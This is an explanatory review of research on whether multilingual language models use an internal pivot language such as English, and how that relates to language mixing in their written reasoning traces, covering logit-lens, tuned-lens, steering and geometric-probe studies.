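# Internal pivot languages in multilingual language models and their appearance in written reasoning

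## Two questions about language inside a reasoning model

Multilingual language models read and write dozens of languages, although most were trained mainly on English text, or on English and Chinese. One common explanation is that a model converts what it reads into an internal form close to one favoured language, called its pivot language, before writing its output. The role of a favoured language has become more visible in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because part of that reasoning sometimes appears in a language the user never used.

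In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is asked in English how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model begins in English and works out that the least common multiple is 60. It then switches to Chinese, though nothing in the question calls for it. In Chinese, it looks for multiples of 60 between 1 and 100 and finds that 60 × 2 = 120 is too large. It returns to English to conclude that only 60 qualifies, and answers in English.

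What happens in a model's hidden layers and how training shaped its written text are separate questions, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. People confuse the two when they say that a model that wrote some of its reasoning in Chinese was "really" thinking in Chinese and the thought slipped out, or when they say the same about English after a model reasons in English about a Hindi question.

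### From text to hidden states and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, the family of open models from Meta on which much of the early work rests, has 32,000 of them. The model replaces each input token with a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step that layer *j* performs at position *i* as

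$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Each layer, in other words, adds something to the vector, and computes that addition from the states at the same position and all earlier ones. The vector's length never changes: 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2, which has 32 layers, and 8,192 in the largest, which has 80. After the last layer, *m*, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix *U*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token *t*, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

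$$z_i = U h_i^{(m)}, \qquad P(x_{i+1} = t) \propto e^{z_{it}}$$

The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and goes through the stack again for the next one.

Hidden states have the same shape at every layer, so a researcher can also apply *U* to a middle layer and see which token already scores highest there. This method, called the logit lens, is the most common way to estimate a model's latent language. Researchers have to estimate it because hidden states carry no language labels. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) treat latent language as an unobserved variable and find that different probes can assign different languages to the same hidden states.

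A model generates a thousand-token trace in a thousand passes through its layers, and the reader sees only the token produced at the end of each pass. Claims about latent language concern the intermediate layers within a pass, while claims about the language of reasoning concern the sequence of tokens that the passes produce. A model could therefore favour English in its middle layers on every pass and still write only Chinese.

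### Why the language of reasoning is free

A model's habits come from several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, in which some languages are far more common than others. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's corpus and Chinese only 0.13%, though the Chinese share was still 2.6 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on selected pairs of prompts and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences between responses to build a reward model, which scores responses automatically, and trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that both later stages favour text in a single language, because the curated responses are mostly monolingual and people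 find such text easier to read.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned scorer with a mechanical check, such as comparing the final number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a stronger one, so it can learn the stronger model's way of reasoning without undergoing reinforcement learning itself.

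A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that such a model writes before its answer. The clearest example of how little a reward may ask of it is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained by RLVR directly on a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two parts of equal weight:

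$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward depended on the final answer, and the format reward depended on whether the tags were in place. A correct solution therefore received the same reward whether its reasoning was in Chinese, English or a mix of the two.

Training can still change the language of the responses. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It acts on the response as written, so if the successful responses to a hard problem tend to be in English, English becomes more likely too, even though no part of the reward is for using it.

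R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within single traces. Guo and colleagues suspect this happened because the pretraining data were mostly in those two languages. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward based on the share of words in the target language.

The same gap can occur in RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recipe for another family of reasoning models in which the reward model scores only the summary that follows the reasoning. To stop language mixing, the developers added a separate penalty that also covers the trace. If the prompt is entirely in English and the response contains non-English tokens, the response receives the lowest score in its batch minus 10. This rule does not penalize an English trace for an Arabic prompt, so a measure against language mixing can still leave most of the world's languages uncovered.

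### Language mixing and language confusion

From here on, language mixing means that a reasoning trace contains text in a language other than the prompt's, from single words to a complete switch. *x1* (2026) uses the term only for languages interleaved at the sentence level and treats a change of the whole thinking language separately. Many papers instead use "code-switching", the linguistic term for bilingual people switching languages in conversation. Mathematical notation does not count as mixing. Li and colleagues filter out formulas before they look for switches, because an *x* in a Chinese proof is not a switch to English.

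Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen series, sometimes used a single English technical term, such as "polynomial long division", in a Chinese sentence, and sometimes switched entirely to English when it got stuck. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gathered about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages, and recorded which language supplied most of the tokens in mixed traces. It was English for most prompt languages but often Chinese for Arabic, Hindi and Thai, which is surprising if one expects models to mix languages that are related or share a script. Models often quoted part of the prompt in its original language and then discussed it in another.

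The amount of language mixing a study finds depends on how it measures mixing. Wang and colleagues identify the language of each line and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution, which rises as more languages appear in more equal shares. A model that reasoned only in English about every Arabic question would score zero, even though every trace had switched languages completely. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, instead report the share of traces whose detected language is the requested one, a measure that detects complete switches but can miss a stray word in another language.

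Language confusion is a different failure, in which a model responds in the wrong language, whether wholly, in some lines or in isolated words. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term to distinguish this error from the natural alternation of bilingual speakers. The paper tested the text delivered to the user. In one severe case, only 0.3% of Llama 2 70B Instruct's responses to Arabic prompts had every line in Arabic. This is a problem for anyone who wanted an answer in Arabic, whereas a user who reads only the answer may not notice language mixing in the trace.

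When a model's reasoning switches out of the language of the problem, its answer sometimes switches too, but not always. Shafique and Marchisio told five reasoning models to reason and answer in the language of the problem, across eight languages and four levels of mathematical difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic for the Arabic problems. At the hardest level, it reasoned in the problem's language less than 90% of the time for five of the eight languages, but answered in the problem's language more than 90% of the time for all eight. For the other four models, both reasoning and answers fell below 90% in at least six languages. In one of them, a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of Bengali problems reasoned in Bengali dropped from 97.9% to 1.6% between the easiest level and the next, and the share answered in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%.

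### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) sets out three possibilities for what language, if any, the hidden layers use. For example, suppose a model is writing a French sentence about a boat and is about to produce *lac*, "lake".

- On the **English-centred** hypothesis, the middle layers hold something close to the English word *lake*, and later layers turn it into French. (For a model trained mainly on another language, that language would take English's place.)
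- On the **language-neutral** hypothesis, the middle layers encode the idea of a lake in a form that belongs to no language, and the choice of French comes later.
- On the **input-language** hypothesis, a model prompted in French works in a French form all the way through, and there is no pivot at all.

Schut and colleagues argue for the English-centred view. In their boat sentence, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B before it wrote the French ones, though this did not happen for grammatical words such as *du*. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) found support for the input-language view, but only in larger models. They gave models multiple-choice questions in many languages. The middle layers of the smaller models favoured the English wording of the answers, while from layer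 22 onwards the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 favoured the wording in the prompt's language. Which hypothesis is right may therefore depend on the model.

The boundary between the English-centred and language-neutral views is also blurry, and Wendler and colleagues are cited in support of both. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists their paper among the support for a language-neutral space, and Schut and colleagues read it in much the same way. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) cites it for the finding that Llama-2 models think in English. Both readings have some basis. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers operate on concepts, in a region of hidden states they call concept space, and that this region lies closer to English than to other languages. If that is right, English is a pivot in the sense that it influences the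 concepts, without the model ever composing an English sentence internally. Much of the disagreement is then about how strong this influence must be before it is fair to say that the model "works in English".

### Existence and exposure

The *existence claim* is that a reasoning model's middle layers favour a particular language, whatever the language of the prompt. The *exposure claim* is that reinforcement learning exposes this preference, which then causes the language switches in reasoning traces. The existence claim could be true even if the exposure claim is false, but the exposure claim depends on the existence claim.

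A model's top layers can override a language preference in its middle layers. When Llama-2 translates a French word into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues find that the English equivalent is more probable in the middle layers, but the correct Chinese word is more probable by the end. A model can therefore have a latent preference for English without writing in English, so something more has to happen before that preference appears in its text.

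Training after pretraining clearly affects how often a model switches language in its written output. Li and colleagues gave the same Chinese mathematics problems to successive members of one model family. The pretrained Qwen2.5-32B switched language at least once on 14.8% of them, and the version with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, trained with RLVR, switched on 77.4%, and its successor QwQ-32B on 29.2%. Pretraining alone could not produce such large differences. The figures could mean that fine-tuning suppressed a preference for English and RLVR exposed it. But they fit equally well with RLVR reinforcing whichever written language led to more correct answers, with the middle layers playing no special part.

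*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows in a small experiment that this rival mechanism is possible. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples first taught a model to reason in either English or Chinese, and to refuse to answer one set of questions when it reasoned in Chinese. Reinforcement learning on a different set, with no reward for language, then improved performance on that set. Performance on the original set collapsed because training had selected the policy that reasons in Chinese. The fine-tuning data had created the link between language and success, so the shift to Chinese can be explained without a pivot language. The set-up is artificial, and the experiment does not show how often real training works this way.

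An English pivot also doesn't explain the direction of some switches. It might explain why a Hindi question leads to English reasoning, but not the Chinese passage in the middle of an English solution about multiples of 60, or the Chinese-dominated traces that Lin and Jurgens collected from Arabic and Thai prompts. A defender of the exposure claim could reply that the middle layers of those particular models favor Chinese, at least for some inputs. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from measurements of the hidden states, because inferring the preference from the traces and then using it to explain them would be circular.

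Even a close match between the language of the hidden layers and that of the written text would not establish the cause, since a pretraining corpus heavy in English could produce both English-like middle layers and better results from reasoning in written English. Wang and colleagues report such a match but acknowledge that they did not trace the language mixing back to its origins in training. To show that the written trace exposes the model's latent language preference, researchers would want to alter that preference and see the trace's language change with it, and to track both during reinforcement learning in the same model.

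## Reading a language from the middle layers

### The logit lens

Before Llama-2 multiplies its final hidden state *h* by the unembedding matrix *U*, it normalises the vector, rescaling it so that its length is always √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries:

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h \rVert_2}\, h$$

(Learned weights also adjust the individual entries, but one can count them as part of the unembedding matrix.) The logit lens needs the same normalisation for the hidden state from layer *j*, before *U* and the softmax:

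$$P(x_{i+1}=t \mid h_i^{(j)}) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot \tilde{h}}}{\sum_{s} e^{u_s \cdot \tilde{h}}}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of *U* for token *t*. A token scores highly when the hidden state points in a similar direction to its row.

A matrix meant for the last layer can give sensible results on earlier ones because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. The final state is the state at layer *j* plus whatever the later layers add:

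$$h_i^{(m)} = h_i^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k\left(h_1^{(k-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(k-1)}\right)$$

If we multiply both sides by *U* and ignore the rescaling, each token's final score is its score at layer *j* plus the contributions of the later layers. A lens reading is therefore the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

That prediction isn't always meaningful. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, notes that the middle layers aren't trained to be read through this matrix, so the readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. The paper uses only the last ten layers, and treats the readings as signs of what can be decoded from a hidden state, not as direct evidence of what the state causes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method doesn't give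 plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because the correction is trained to match the model's final prediction. If a middle layer favoured English before the model produced Chinese, the correction would tend to remove the English they were looking for.

### From *fleur* to 花

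The paper by Wendler and colleagues appeared in February 2024 and was, to their knowledge, the first to test empirically whether language models use an internal pivot. They illustrate the method with a short translation prompt that contains no English. Each of the first four lines pairs a French word with its Chinese equivalent, such as *neige* with 雪 (snow) and *montagne* with 山 (mountain). The fifth line gives *fleur*, the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 花 (flower).

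With the lens applied at that last position in the smallest Llama-2, the final layer correctly ranks 花 first, but the middle layers rank "flower" first. Because the input is French and the output is Chinese, the English word needs an explanation other than being left over from the input or being an early version of the output.

One example proves little, but testing many words is difficult because a token often doesn't reveal its language. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German. Shared scripts cause the same problem, since 花 means "flower" in both Chinese and Japanese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study of reasoning in Japanese, could use the lens only to separate English tokens from non-English ones, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

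Wendler and colleagues fixed the correct answer in advance and compared only its Chinese and English versions. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and found 139, mostly nouns. They could then use the logit lens to read off the probabilities of, for example, 花 and "flower" at each layer. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because the lens may give most of the probability to unrelated tokens.

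They repeated the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, many of which consist of several tokens. For these, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. "Flower", for example, could begin with "f", "fl" or "flow". They dropped any word that could start with the same token as its English translation, such as the French *photographier*, because "photo" would count towards both languages.

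The words appeared in three tasks. The translation task has the same form as the *fleur* prompt, and its Chinese version used 353 prompts with German, French or Russian source words. In the repetition task, the prompt contains four Chinese words, each followed by itself, and the model has to repeat a fifth. In the cloze task, the model has to fill in a missing word, such as the word for what people use to play soccer and basketball. GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and a translation program converted them into the other languages.

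### Three phases

On the Chinese translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of Llama-2 behaved similarly. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, and it later declined. The Chinese word's probability rose slowly, overtook the English word's, and then rose steeply in the last five layers.

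Wendler and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the whole distribution over tokens, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$$

With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. For translation into Chinese, the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model fall into three phases:

- In layers 1–40, the entropy is about 14 bits, which is what one would get from roughly 16,000 equally likely tokens. The lens finds almost nothing here.
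- In layers 41–70, the entropy is only 1 to 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally likely tokens, and English dominates.
- In layers 71–80, the entropy stays low and Chinese dominates.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that during the first phase, which covers half of the layers, the model is still processing its input, for instance by joining the tokens of a split word or combining words into larger units. The lens doesn't show this work because it can only detect progress towards the next token.

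In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states and tokens for translations from German to Chinese, English tokens formed one cluster and Chinese tokens another. The path of a typical translation went through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The middle states therefore seem to be close to English tokens in general, not just to the correct English word.

### Token energy

Wendler and colleagues reject the interpretation that Llama-2 translates *fleur* into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. They base this on a geometric measurement they call token energy, which estimates how much of a hidden state matters for immediately predicting the next token.

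A token's score depends only on the part of the hidden state that points along that token's row in *U*. A hidden state can also have parts that are nearly at right angles to all the rows, and these barely affect the scores, so the lens doesn't detect them. Later layers may still use them, for instance as a record that the answer should be in Chinese.

To measure the relevant part, take the cosine of the angle between the hidden state *h* and every token row, square it and average over all *v* tokens. Then divide by the same average for pairs of token rows, so that the result has a natural scale:

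$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert_2^2 \,/\, \lVert h \rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length 1, and the subscript *F* marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *E* is 0 for a hidden state at right angles to all the tokens and 1 for a hidden state as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

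In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stays at around 20% until about layer 70, then rises to about 30% just as the prediction switches from English to Chinese. It does not rise similarly when English becomes the dominant prediction around layer 41. If the model selected the English word the same way it later selects the Chinese one, we might expect two rises.

At first sight, it's puzzling that the lens can be so confident about "flower" when so little of the hidden state points towards any token. The explanation lies in the softmax, which turns small differences in angle into large differences in probability. The normalised hidden states in this model have a length of about 90, and the token rows have an average length of 1.52. Suppose that the cosine between the hidden state and the row for "flower" is 0.10, and that for 花 it is 0.08. Both angles are then close to 90 degrees.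 But the scores are about 13.7 and 10.9, and "flower" comes out about 15 times as probable as 花. (The cosines are invented for illustration.)

Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that layers 41–70 hold a concept, along with information about the context and the target language. Because so much of the training data was English, the concept of a flower lies closer to the token "flower" than to 花, and the lens outputs the English word. The last ten layers then discard information not needed to predict the next token and move the state towards the Chinese word.

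The evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. Low token energy means that the hidden state must contain more than the English word. But a state that contained a code for the English word plus a great deal of other information would also have low token energy. Wendler and colleagues present the concept space as a model consistent with their observations, and acknowledge that they understand little of its structure. Activation patching is a more direct test, in which a hidden state is moved from one prompt to another to see which concept and language come with it.

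### Exceptions and later models

The detour through English is weaker when the model only has to repeat a word. For Chinese, it almost disappears, and the probability of the Chinese word rises at the same time as that of the English word, or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is responsible. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The model may be able to copy a word that has its own token without going through the concept first.

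Their own test with Estonian makes this explanation less convincing. Estonian is rare in Llama-2's training data, and only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. Yet on the repetition task, Estonian behaved most like Chinese, overtaking English as early as the middle layers. When the model translated into Estonian, the usual English phase returned. The task therefore seems to matter as well as the tokens, which makes sense if copying needs less understanding than translating.

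The smallest Llama-2 never gave the correct word in the Estonian cloze task. The correct word was slightly more probable in the middle layers, where the lens showed English, than in the final layer. This is weak evidence that the model sometimes roughly represented the answer but failed to produce it in Estonian.

Models other than Llama-2 show the same basic pattern. Wendler and colleagues found it in Mistral-7B. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build an open model for Southeast Asian languages, tracked two 7-billion-parameter models on the Chinese cloze task during training. Throughout training, English dominated at intermediate layers such as layer 24, and Chinese increasingly took over in deeper ones. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) combined the lens with activation patching. They found that newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models default to English in their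 intermediate layers, and that the actual output language is selected later.

The strength of the English phase varies between models, though. Bayazit and colleagues ran similar translation, repetition and cloze tasks on three models, excluding English as a source or target language. English was a strong competitor to the correct word in Llama-2-7B, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B. The models' multilingual ability increases in the same order.

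### From single words to sentences

Single nouns with one correct answer are easy to measure, but they aren't much like ordinary writing. Schut and colleagues (February 2025) applied the lens to whole sentences that four models wrote freely. Each model generated 720 sentences from prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For every word, they checked whether an English equivalent had appeared among the tokens that the lens decoded from the model's hidden states. If so, they say that the model "routed" the word through English.

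Schut and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which English words counted as equivalents. For each word, they gave it the sentence so far and a list of the English words that the lens had found, and it scored the best match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). They counted scores of 4 or 5, and checked 100 of the judgments by hand. One worked example in their instructions gives "vessel" a 3 as a match for the Dutch *vaas* (vase), which is too low to count. Another accepts "how" as a close synonym of *waarop* ("on which"). Such leniency makes the absolute shares less reliable than the comparisons between models.

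| Model | Main training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The average share of words that a model routes through English falls as its number of training languages rises. Schut and colleagues note that this can't be the whole explanation, because French and German are major training languages for both Mixtral and Llama, yet Mixtral routes a larger share of words through English in both languages. They suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya doesn't fit that idea well, since it has half as many parameters as Llama but the lowest average share. The table covers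 only four models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't separate these causes.

Aya's low share agrees with other work on the same model family. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 activates representations of related languages when it translates, whereas English-centred models rely on a single pivot.

Words spelled the same in two languages create a further problem. When the lens decodes "water" while a model is writing Dutch, the token could be English or Dutch. Of the words Schut and colleagues chose for their prompts, 14 are spelled the same in English and Dutch, and about as many are in English and French. They mark the share of routed words that these homographs could explain, but they can't tell which of those words went through English. Mandarin avoids the problem, because no Chinese word looks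 like an English one. The share of Mandarin words routed through English still ranges from 41% in Aya to 71% in Gemma, so shared spelling can't account for the overall result.

The models often chose nouns and verbs in English first, but Aya and Llama rarely did so for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. For example, when Llama continued the Dutch phrase *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own"), it chose the verb *kweken* ("grow") in English first, but not *en* ("and"). The word "growing" appeared in the hidden states several tokens before Llama wrote *kweken*, which may mean that the model was planning ahead in English.

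This pattern counts against the idea that a model composes a complete English sentence and then translates it. If the model did that, the small words should appear in English too. However, the method may undercount the small words that do appear in English. For example, the French *du* corresponds to two English words, "of the", so the judge often has no single English token to find.

### Steering with English vectors

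The lens shows what one can decode from a hidden state, but a model could ignore the English-like part of that state. Schut and colleagues therefore also tried changing the hidden states. They added a steering vector *v* to the hidden state at a chosen layer, scaled by a factor γ:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

To steer towards "good", for instance, one takes the hidden states for sentences about "good" and subtracts those for sentences about "bad". For a word with no natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", one subtracts those for a general set of sentences instead. The experiment covered 72 words in five languages, with ten sentences for building the vectors and ten prompts for testing them in each language. GPT-4o wrote the text and native speakers corrected it. A typical prompt, *Il a vu un* ("He saw a"), could continue with the intended word, "animal", or with many others.

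Each test used two vectors together, one for the topic and one for the output language, so a topic vector taken from English sentences could be paired with a vector for Dutch output. Schut and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the output didn't become repetitive or nonsensical. They tried a range of layers and reported the best ones. Steering worked at about 20–40% of the layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

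Topic vectors from English generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal concept space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. The vectors for one topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they had a lot in common but still differed by source language.

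Another possible explanation for the English advantage is that the models were trained on far more English text and their vocabularies split English words into fewer tokens. In Mixtral, the target words average 1.31 tokens in English and 3.52 in Mandarin. A vector built from Mandarin sentences might therefore be a noisier estimate of the same topic, in which case English vectors would work better even in a language-neutral space.

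Later steering experiments make the English advantage look less general. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards positive or negative sentiment in 11 languages. They built one vector from English word lists and another from lists in all 11 languages. The multilingual vector worked better for most medium- and low-resource languages, such as Javanese and Hausa. The English vectors were so large that they overwhelmed the more compact representations of low-resource languages, and the output collapsed. Some of the English vector's weakness may therefore come from its size rather than its direction.

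Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steered four models to use metaphor, idiom, irony or sarcasm in six languages. Steering vectors from other languages sometimes outperformed a language's own vector. When Qwen3-8B wrote in English, English vectors produced the intended figure of speech 21.9% of the time, while vectors from other languages averaged 26.0%. Bengali vectors, among the more useful, raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for German vectors. These results are hard to explain if the model's concepts are simply English ones.

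Liu and colleagues then averaged the vectors from the other languages. The average worked at least as well as a language's own vector. When they removed the overlap with the average from the language's own vector, the remainder worked worse. They conclude that the languages share part of the direction. This result and that of Schut and colleagues can both be right, because one study targeted figures of speech and the other everyday words, and they used different models. But since a Bengali vector can work in German, an English vector's success in Dutch is no longer good evidence on its own of an English space.

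### Concepts or English?

Schut and colleagues offer two explanations for reaching a different conclusion from Wendler and colleagues. First, the tasks differ. A prompt with one correct next token may focus the model on that token, while free writing allows several continuations and includes words of every kind. Second, a model may hold several representations of a concept and use only some of them when it writes. Wendler and colleagues would then have measured how the model encodes a concept, and the steering experiments would show which representation it uses.

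The steering result is evidence against a concept space that treats all languages equally, but Wendler and colleagues had already described theirs as biased towards English, and an English vector might well work best in such a space. The lens can't settle whether the middle layers encode English words or concepts that lie close to them either, because it would decode "flower" in both cases. It may also overstate the strength of English in free text, where Bayazit and colleagues found that it assigned substantially more probability to English than it did with fixed answers.

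Another experiment by Schut and colleagues gives some support to each view. They first located where the models store the capitals of countries, and found that the same facts sat in similar layers whatever the language of the question. They then asked whether a hidden state might be the sum of a fact and a language:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$

$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

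If so, mixing the two states in proportions α and 1 − α should leave the fact unchanged and alter only the language:

$$\alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

When the researchers fed such mixtures into the later layers, accuracy generally stayed between the models' accuracies in the two languages, as it would if both languages shared a representation of the fact. But the models were most likely to answer in English, so the shared representation seems to favor English output.

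## Whether different probes find the same internal language

When the logit lens decodes "flower" from a middle layer, the English may come from the hidden state or from the way the lens reads it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore treat latent language as a measurement problem. For a hidden state *h* and a list of candidate languages, a probe gives each language $\ell$ an estimated probability:

$$q(\ell) \approx \Pr(Z = \ell \mid h)$$

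Researchers cannot directly check an estimate of the latent language, *Z*, but they can apply several probes to the same hidden states and see whether the results match.

Decoding probes, such as the logit lens, turn a hidden state into tokens and identify the language of those tokens. Geometric probes compare the hidden state with the states that the model produces when it processes text in each language, without using the vocabulary.

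### The tuned lens

The logit lens decodes a hidden state as if the later layers added nothing, but they often add vectors that are far from zero on average, and the same feature can point in different directions at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured the gap between the lens's average distribution over tokens and the model's own, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model is about 75 times larger than the other. A lens that always gives too much weight to certain tokens could show English where the hidden state has no special connection to English.

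The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before decoding it. Each layer *j* gets its own matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only $A_j$ and $b_j$, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the one the model produces after its last layer:

$$\min_{A_j,\, b_j}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( P_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_j(h^{(j)}) \right) \right]$$

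The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

This training target explains why Wendler and colleagues worried that a tuned lens would remove the English signal. If a middle layer encodes "flower" and also that the output should be Chinese, the lens's correction can lower the loss by combining the two to produce 花. A Chinese reading then shows that the hidden state contains enough information to work out the Chinese word, but not that the model has already done so.

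In *Indic-TunedLens*, Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of the same correction, regarding unstable or English-looking readings for Indian languages as a fault in the projection that a better lens should remove. They trained a tuned lens for Sarvam-1, an Indian multilingual model, on text in ten Indian languages and English. On a Hindi economics question, a standard tuned lens designed for English-centred models gave erratic readings that leaned towards English tokens, while their lens gave more meaningful Hindi readings.

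The comparison shows that the text used to fit a lens affects the language it finds. The English may still reflect a real pivot, because fitting a lens to Hindi text trains it to produce Hindi whether or not the model has an English pivot. The new lens was also still poor at predicting the model's output. In layers 5–20, its top token matched the model's final choice only 3–6% of the time for Indian languages, although the logit lens did worse.

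### The geometric probe

The geometric probe comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They gave two small models, mGPT and BLOOM, the same 100 sentences in each of nine languages and collected the hidden states at every layer. They compressed the states to fewer dimensions, keeping 98% of the variance. At each layer, they then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language: a cloud of points with a centre $\mu_L$ and a shape $\Sigma_L$. Together, the nine clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. If every language is equally likely beforehand, the probability that a hidden state belongs to language *T* is

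$$P(T \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_T, \Sigma_T)}{\sum_{L} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_L, \Sigma_L)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a language's cloud at that point.

If a model converted everything into English, its internal states for French or Arabic text should resemble those for English text. For each of nine languages, Shani and Basirat averaged the probability assigned to it when the text was in one of the other eight. This average was close to zero in the first and last layers. In the middle layers, it was around 0.1 for most languages, and English did not stand out. Hindi scored highest, reaching 0.20 in one layer of mGPT, but the researchers could not establish why. They conclude that the middle layers hold a shared space with no dominant language.

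An even split among nine languages would give each 0.11, so scores near 0.1 suggest that the probe often could not distinguish the languages in these layers. This is consistent with a shared space. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* and found a shared space even in a small model they had trained without any English.

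The clouds may also capture things other than language. The tokens that the probe most confidently assigned to a foreign language were mainly punctuation marks and proper nouns, and the English and French nouns among them were mostly cognates and loanwords such as "club". BLOOM's training data didn't include Czech or Icelandic, and 37% of its Czech tokens fell in the Icelandic cloud. The two languages are not closely related, so the probe may have responded to how unfamiliar the text was, or how finely the tokeniser had split it.

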